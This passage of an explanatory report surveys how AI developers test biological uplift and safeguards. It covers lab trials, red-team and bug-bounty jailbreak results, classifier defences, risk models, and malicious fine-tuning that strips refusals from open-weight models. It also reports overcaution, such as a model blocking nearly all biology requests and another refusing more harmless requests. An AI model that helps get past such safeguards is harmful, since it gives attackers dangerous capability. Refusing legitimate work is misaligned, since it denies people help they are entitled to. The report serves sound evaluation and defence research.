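| Triples success | 19.8% | 100 | 165 |
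| Raises success fivefold | 33% | 32 | 53 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so needs fewer people than a two-sided test. Even so, they needed about 250 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate with 80% power, and they had about 77. If models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed it about three times in five.

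Behavioural scientists often settle for 80% power, but Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% in trials of harmful abilities, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. However, their example of the smallest effect worth detecting is a fivefold increase, which the Cambridge trial was large enough to detect. That threshold is too lenient for biological weapons, because a model that tripled the number of successful attacks would be a disaster.

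When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, researchers choose the largest uplift they would accept, such as a ratio of 2. Afterwards, they assume the true uplift is at least that large and test whether the results contradict this. A tiny trial will rarely rule out such an uplift, because its results are compatible with a wide range of values. With an ordinary significance test, by contrast, a developer could get a reassuring result by recruiting fewer people.

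A confidence interval is a quick way to do the same check. For the core tasks, the 95% interval around the ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If Hong and colleagues had set a limit of 3, the models would have passed because the whole interval lies below it, but they would have failed with a limit of 2. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple novices' success at these tasks, but it does not rule out a doubling. Researchers have to set the limit in advance, because otherwise a company could choose one that its results satisfy.

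### Larger gains on a computer

Also in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published much more striking results in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did coding and longer problems, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of these two conditions.

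Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This overstates the result a little, because they label the interval as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Their adjusted accuracy figures rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The effect is still large, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

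On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts without models scored 31.0%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and much of the novices' score may have been the models' own work, so these results don't show that the novices had become better virologists than the experts.

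The models' scores when working alone support this explanation. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. Models alone also did better on most of the other tests. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But some participants had found questions from that test online, so their advantage may not have come from working with the models.

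Models gave no benefit on one long virology design task, where the control group scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%. Everyone doing the task received the scientific paper that described the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this paper gave the control group what a model would otherwise have helped them find. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from locating the right source. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

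### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials took place around mid-2025, and participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models do not explain the difference in results.

The tasks differed much more. A novice can succeed on a written test by copying a correct answer from a model. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the advice, notice when the cells look unhealthy and work out what went wrong, and one bad instruction can set the work back by days. The core result in Cambridge also required success at three difficult tasks, whereas a person can answer one virology question correctly after getting the last five wrong.

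The trials also differed in how easily they could detect an effect. Zhang and colleagues compared many separate answers. For their main result, Hong and colleagues had only one yes-or-no outcome per person, and almost all were no. When they looked at partial progress, they found signs of a benefit too.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Models from 2025 gave novices much better answers to biology questions and probably gave them some help in the laboratory, but far less than the test scores suggest. A developer that relied on written tests alone would have overestimated how much its model could help a novice make a virus. The Cambridge result does not prove that models are harmless, especially when the user already has laboratory experience.

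### Trials with experts

Anthropic has run several trials with trained scientists, each of which ended in a written plan. In its April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, it gave biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons 16 working hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable.

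| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than a control group of six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and even the best one had two critical failures. A single critical failure is enough to make a procedure fail, so the better average did not yet produce a working method. It did bring the procedures closer to something a specialist could repair.

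The biologists also did no better than the model working alone, so their training seems to have added little on this task. The model-only condition is useful because it allows this comparison.

Small groups make these figures unreliable. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those using the older Opus 4.5, but they also had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four, so the reason is unclear. Vaccaro and colleagues note a similar inconsistency in their review of earlier trials. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own trial, which involved planning how to acquire a biological weapon, the uplift ratio was 2.1 and statistically significant. In the trial for its successor, on a task with the same description, the ratio for 3.7 Sonnet was 1.5 and not significant. Most of the trials in the review that showed no significant effect were either too small to rule out a worrying one or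 had no reported size.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in June with even smaller groups. Seven chemists with PhDs planned how to make a new chemical weapon with the model's help, while three others had only the internet. The company reported significant uplift, and the participants felt the model had substituted for expertise they lacked. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference. The plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested physics, and the model could not work out how to produce the weapon at the required scale.

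A harmless exercise gave a stronger sign that models can replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models, and asked each pair to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that the markers estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

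Nobody did the rice exercise without a model, so the markers could only guess how much time it saved. The ranking also changed when Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs. This time the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the markers could not reliably tell whose work was whose. Both rounds suggest that a good model leaves specialists with only a small advantage in planning. But Anthropic would have needed a control group to measure uplift, and its account of the human tests of Mythos 5.1 does not describe one.

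### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whose uplift matters most. One argument for testing novices is that very few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, and this shortage is itself a protection. Zhang and colleagues worry that models are increasing the number of people who could get the knowledge to try. Trials with novices are also cheaper, since universities have far more undergraduates than experienced virologists.

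The case for testing experts is that they can make better use of a model, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer before it ruins a month's work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do either. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their later work. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 was more helpful to people with more expertise.

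Experts may need less help. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview could already devise largely feasible attacks, so the model mostly saved them time. Several thought it helped most in the subjects they knew least, but one pointed out that people may not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field.

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a model triples that chance. The expected number of successes rises from one to three. Suppose also that ten experts try, each with a 20% chance, and the model raises it to 30%. Their expected successes rise from two to three. The uplift ratio is 3 for novices and 1.5 for experts, and the model adds two expected successes among novices and one among experts. But if an expert's attack would kill ten times as many people, the experts' smaller uplift is more dangerous. Nobody knows the real numbers, so there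 is good reason to test both groups.

Biologists with ordinary laboratory training, who fall between novices and specialists, may be the most important group. They can carry out a procedure and notice when it fails, but lack the specialist knowledge that models increasingly supply. In the rice exercise, people like this nearly matched the specialists in written work. So far, the large laboratory trial has tested novices, and Anthropic's trials have tested what scientists can write. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would show whether better plans lead to better results, but it would be expensive, and choosing a safe task would take particular care.

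### Models change faster than trials finish

Before the trial ended, the model group in Cambridge got access to two new models, GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The results appeared in February 2026. By August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues show that models' advice on the Cambridge tasks became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A newer model recommended the right DNA fragments where an older one got them wrong.

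The estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to models that are now well behind the best. Novices with a current model would probably do better, but no public laboratory trial of similar size seems to have measured by how much.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to forecast uplift from cheaper tests. Researchers would take the models that have already been through trials and look for a formula linking their uplift ratios to their scores on automated tests:

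*U* ≈ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *βₙBMₙ*.

Each *BM* is a model's score on one automated test, and each *β* is how much the predicted uplift changes when that score goes up by one point. Researchers could put a new model's scores into the formula and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worryingly high.

This is a good long-term aim, but there is too little data to do it well now. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only a handful of trials, which used different tasks and scoring methods, and several of them published no uplift figure. Automated tests are also a doubtful guide to laboratory work, as the difference between the two trials of novices shows. Saturated tests would not help either, because their scores can barely rise.

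It would be more practical to repeat the same laboratory tasks with each major generation of models. Much of the time in a first trial goes on designing safe tasks, recruiting people and finding out how hard the work is. The Cambridge researchers have published their analysis code and now know how often novices succeed unaided, so a second trial could start with a realistic sample size. It could also track novices' progress through the 22 steps from the beginning, so that researchers could detect a change in what models add long before many novices could finish.

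## How are safeguards tested before release?

An uplift trial estimates how much a model without safeguards could help someone do harm. The public gets the model with safeguards, so the developer also needs to know how much effort it takes to get past them. This is difficult to measure because testers could fail either because the safeguards are strong or because the testers aren't good enough.

### Five steps for one product

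The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, describes a five-step process in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that helps university biologists plan experiments, but its tests show that the underlying model could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

First, the company states what the safeguards must achieve. Its terms of use forbid customers to develop biological weapons, but that is a rule for customers. The institute suggests rewriting such rules as testable requirements for the safeguards that specify the attackers and assumptions. For example, the company might require its safeguards to stop a person with a science degree and $30,000 from getting detailed help with the virus, even after 160 hours of trying.

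Second, the developer lists its safeguards, which the institute sorts into three groups. System safeguards, such as trained refusals and classifiers, stop people using the product from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as checking that a customer works at a university, keep attackers from gaining access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups effective, for example by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks.

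Third, the company gathers evidence. It could run a stored collection of known jailbreaks against the chatbot, which is cheap and easy to repeat but doesn't cover new attacks. It could use another AI model to search for new ones. It could also hire a red team, which costs more but is usually the best guide to what a determined person could do. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or to check it.

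Fourth, the company plans when to test again. New jailbreaks appear after release, so a good result in March may be out of date by June. The company might test every three months and after every change to the model.

Fifth, the company judges whether the evidence and the plan meet the requirement. If two of eight testers got detailed help with the virus after 60 hours, the safeguards have failed, because the company required 160. The company can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. It could also lower the requirement, but anyone reviewing the documents would see the change, which is a good reason to write the requirement down first. The institute recommends showing the reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

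Anthropic followed much the same order in a May 2025 report on its safeguards. The report begins with a threat model and a list of safeguards, and ends with an assessment of whether the safeguards are sufficient overall and a plan for assessing them further.

### What makes a red team informative

A company learns very little if five employees spend an afternoon trying to get something dangerous out of its chatbot and then give up. NIST's draft guideline explains what a more useful test requires.

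The team needs a specific goal and a way to measure success. For the chatbot, the goal might be to get it to answer eight set questions in at least half the detail the model would give without safeguards. NIST says a safe stand-in task should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. If the stand-in is harder, a team could fail at it even though an attacker could cause the real harm.

Testers need to know how to jailbreak a model, and they need to know the subject well enough to notice when an answer is wrong. NIST also asks developers to compare the testing team's skill, time and money with a real attacker's. A criminal may be able to spend six months on a jailbreak, but few red teams have that long before a release. Developers can compensate by making the testers' work easier, for example by dividing the task into parts or giving them more access than the public will have. Testers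 should also know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker could find out.

NIST suggests finding the least access testers need to succeed. If they can get the virus instructions only by altering the model's weights, offering the model through an API may be acceptable even though publishing the weights would not be.

NIST prefers testers who are independent of the developer and have no reason to hold back. An employee with shares in the company may lose money if a successful attack delays the launch. Bored testers also make safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest hiring contractors without shares, paying them a bonus for successful attacks, and dropping those who do much worse than the others.

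Red-teamers need legal protection because they deliberately break a product's terms of service in their work. NIST suggests waiving those terms and any legal liability. Without that waiver, a skilled outsider may decide the work is too risky.

Developers also have to decide whether to tell testers when an answer is correct. A real novice often can't recognize a wrong answer and may lose weeks following bad advice. Giving testers this feedback therefore makes the test harder on the safeguards than real misuse would be, but overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

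### Results with and without safeguards

A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers may have good safeguards, or it may not know the answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to report results for the model both with and without its safeguards. The two results together give four possibilities:

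| | Reliably refuses harmful requests | Often helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Low risk | Probably safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe through an API if the developer protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on several models from 2024. They used a set of chemistry questions to estimate each model's knowledge, and 39 openly dangerous requests to see whether it would help. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% for knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. If a developer considers any knowledge score above 60% dangerous, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom right of the table and o1 in the bottom left. If the limit is 80%, both move up to the top row.

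The 39 requests were plain, so the results don't show how long o1 would have resisted a skilled attacker. Bowen and colleagues ask developers to test that separately.

A developer might need only one good result to make a convincing "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one form of safety case that relies on what the model cannot do and another that relies on the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argue that the other result still helps with planning. If a weak model has poor safeguards, the developer knows to fix them before the next model arrives. A developer that knows only that its model refuses harmful requests cannot tell how much damage a jailbreak would do.

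In their early 2025 survey, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both, and praised OpenAI's report on o1 as an exception. Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes both kinds of results because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to jailbreak the biology chatbot and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So the test is good evidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%, but the rate could well be 0.5%, or zero.

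A rate of 1% is not reassuring. Someone who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63. Longer tests give tighter limits:

| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate | Chance in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
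| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

To be confident that the chance of at least one successful attack in 100 attempts is below 5%, a company would need to run about 5,800 test attacks and see them all fail. A popular product may receive far more attacks than any red team can make.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but attackers' attempts usually aren't. A person who fails learns something about what the safeguards block and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise with practice. Once a method works, the attacker can reuse it and post it online, and anyone who copies it may go from almost no chance of success to near certainty. Dependence also makes a test in which no attack succeeds less informative, because a tester who tries 300 small variations on a bad idea has effectively tested only one idea.

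Counting people and hours is often more informative than counting attempts. Suppose 20 testers each spend 50 hours on the chatbot and all fail. By the same arithmetic, up to 14% of similar people might succeed in 50 hours. With 100 such attackers, that could mean 14 successes, and any one of those 14 people could publish the method.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. The chemistry list allowed explanations of school chemistry and blocked help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers translated and reworded them and added simulated jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier to check requests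 and another to score each answer as it was generated, so the system could cut off a harmful answer partway through. The developer can cover a new threat by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) on ten forbidden questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six.

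This is a good result, but the active testers spent an average of only about 26 hours each. Even if none of 183 people succeeds, up to 1.6% of similar people might do so with similar effort. The bounty also paid nothing for extra detail once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to develop a stronger attack.

Anthropic could not have sold the prototype, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and needed 23.7% more computing power. In an automated test about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so their results are weaker evidence about the version Anthropic could use.

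The exercise also exposed mistakes outside the classifiers. A programming error let users see a little more of an answer after the system had flagged it. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the marking scheme with long answers that earned points without being very useful.

Further testing found weaknesses in the design, partly because the second classifier judged each answer without seeing the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a classifier read the request and answer together, then reduced the computation needed by screening traffic in two stages. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail it would give without safeguards.

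| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Computing cost, compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, using the main model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last system clearly costs less than the older design, but its security advantage is less certain. If it were just as weak, testers would have expected to find three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. However, testers found four jailbreaks that got the older design to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours, and found none for the last system in about 1,736 hours.

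The bounty for the two-stage system in the third row produced no universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore measures what its participants can do under its rules, and better-equipped people may do more.

An attack that gets past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered hard science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Testers should therefore grade the quality of the answers they extract. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack might reduce quality less, so developers can't rely on this effect.

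### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Before it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tested the new cybersecurity classifiers on realistic hacking tasks. It chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure by the model would be due to the safeguards and not a lack of ability. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

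The results depended heavily on who was attacking:

- *Public bounty.* In about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours, participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked on single, simpler tasks. They were attacking the older Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.
- *Private bounty.* Participants made 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 itself, and all failed.
- *Automated attacker.* A helpful-only Claude model got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks. It had managed 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, with those models' usual safeguards.
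- *Specialist companies.* Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox, after five days spent adapting an earlier jailbreak. 10a Labs failed to get ransomware in about 20 hours.
- *UK AI Security Institute.* Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that drew out answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one.

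The institute succeeded early, while 100,000 attempts in the bounty produced almost nothing. The bounty's rules explain at least part of the difference. Participants could not use the API, which prevented highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private bounty was also so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested. Participants who expect to win nothing may stop trying, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

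The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the number of hours it needed does not show how Fable 5 compares with other models. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. That is fair for long attacks, which could do the most damage, but it overstates the protection against single questions, where one skilled team needed only hours.

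The September results for Fable 5.1 were similar. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5, and Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity".

### How serious is a jailbreak?

The word "critical" comes from an attempt to settle arguments about what counts as a real jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic later pointed out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behaviour while others make a model much more dangerous, and that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe the difference.

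Anthropic has proposed a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, short for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. IT Brief New Zealand lists its four measures:

- *Capability gain:* whether the attacker gets more than public tools and sources already offer.
- *Breadth:* how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation:* how readily someone could turn the result into a real attack.
- *Discoverability:* how easily others could find the same method.

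The method Amazon researchers found in June would probably score low on the first measure, because much weaker models could write the same attack code.

A shared scale for rating jailbreaks is useful. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5. But a developer that rates its own failures has a reason to rate them low, and one that says it knows of no critical jailbreak may still know of slightly less serious ones. Ratings can also go out of date, because a method that very few people could have found becomes easy to discover once one of them posts it.

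### Testing for too many refusals

A model that refuses everything will pass any red-team test, so developers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with requests on sensitive but legitimate subjects in seven languages. The model refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app.

Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology requests at the time, even though those rates look excellent. Either the test had few ordinary biology questions, or it did not count handing a question to another model as a refusal. An over-refusal test should include many questions from people whose honest work most resembles misuse.

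Testing safeguards on ordinary traffic alone isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 conversations to estimate that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. They found a larger increase for chemistry questions.

Testing whether a model refuses harmless requests, as well as whether it refuses harmful ones, can reveal trade-offs. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Publishing only the first result would have made the change seem to have no downside.

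### From red-team hours to expected harm

None of these tests directly shows whether the safeguards are good enough, which is the question in the fifth step. A test might show that an expert needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak, but not whether that is enough to stop a poisoner. Clymer and colleagues propose a safety case that turns such a figure into an estimate of harm.

The developer collects a representative set of harmful requests and records how long testers take to get each one answered. It tells testers when it would have banned their accounts and, since actually banning them is impractical, adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account. The result is a curve showing how much time an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards to get a given number of answers.

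The next step is to estimate the risk *R* in a year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt an attack, and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* with the product and without it, and the difference is the risk that the product adds.

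Safeguards affect *p*(*t*), an attacker's chance of success after time *t*. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the attack would take 30 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

In an invented example, 50 people a year attempt an attack, and the safeguards double the time that everything takes:

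| Time before giving up | People | Chance of success without the product | With the product, unguarded | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 months | 15 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 5 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The safeguards reduce the number of successes the product would add from 0.37 a year to 0.07, or about one every 14 years. Whether this is acceptable depends on the damage a success would cause and on the limit the developer set.

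Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. One important assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, yet a capable chatbot might encourage more people to try. If 50 more equally patient people tried, the expected number of successes would rise to 0.22 and the added risk would rise from 0.07 to 0.18.

The model also assumes that attackers would ask an AI system with safeguards the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask one without. A real attacker who met a refusal might look in a textbook or ask one with weaker safeguards, and return only for what was missing. The delay would then be shorter than an estimate based on the red team's hours. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers start with the easiest requests and use any resource that a novice could.

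Clymer and colleagues' example covers novices with less than $30,000, so a developer would need a separate argument for skilled attackers. Specialists in such threats have to supply most of the numbers, including how many people would attempt an attack and how patient they are, and there is little evidence to check those guesses against. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is still better than an unexplained statement that the safeguards are "robust", because a critic can change one number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

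The assumption that attempts are independent fails completely when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In the invented example, the added risk would then rise towards 0.37, about five times its previous level. To deal with this, Clymer and colleagues continue the red-team tests after release and require the developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

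Repairing safeguards within a month may be fast enough to stop a novice who needs half a year to make a virus, but it is far too slow for hacking, where someone with a working jailbreak might break into a hospital's network the same afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an unsolved problem. Developers can't count on repairing safeguards in time to stop them, so they have a stronger reason to block a wide margin of borderline requests from the first day.

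## What can a developer do when the model's weights are public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't repair the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded. It therefore has to do most of its work against misuse beforehand, by testing the model with the kinds of changes an attacker might make, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or deciding to keep the weights private.

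### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, close accounts, update filters or recall it. It can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it, and a fraudster has good reason not to. Copies also spread quickly. The hosting site Hugging Face reported 410,074 downloads in one month for *GLM-5.3*, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and listed 37 compressed versions.

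A model released with public weights keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo even methods designed to resist tampering.

Testing only the version that the developer plans to release can give a badly misleading result. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than human experts. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that anyone assessing an open-weight release should test the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model.

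### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as this attacker would, a method they call "malicious fine-tuning".

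They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it public and internal collections of biology problems. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the answers.

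Wallace and colleagues made one comparison with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. To estimate marginal risk, they made a second comparison with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

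The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network would probably be noticed before then.

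OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase biological risk, and their results contributed to the decision to go ahead.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what a well-funded attacker could get from the weights. But the training data was limited and the tools were simple, so a real attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The comparison with o3 makes gpt-oss look less dangerous than it is, because OpenAI can monitor and ban people who use o3, so an open-weight model with the same abilities is riskier.

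The result of a worst-case test also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers can apply newer training methods to the released weights. A test run in 2025 covers only the methods known at the time.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data is the most promising way to build a safeguard into the weights, but reducing the amount of dangerous material may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss. Even so, the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general abilities and was trained without this reduction.

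O'Brien and colleagues went further and tried to remove the relevant documents altogether. They trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered data. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. It passed documents with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them.
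2. A classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to keep.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the program had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. With the classifier, they discarded about 5% in the final phase. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

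The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a test of weapons-related biology, and the researchers saw no drop in performance on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

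The filtered models also gained no dangerous knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, which could remove that safeguard by accident.

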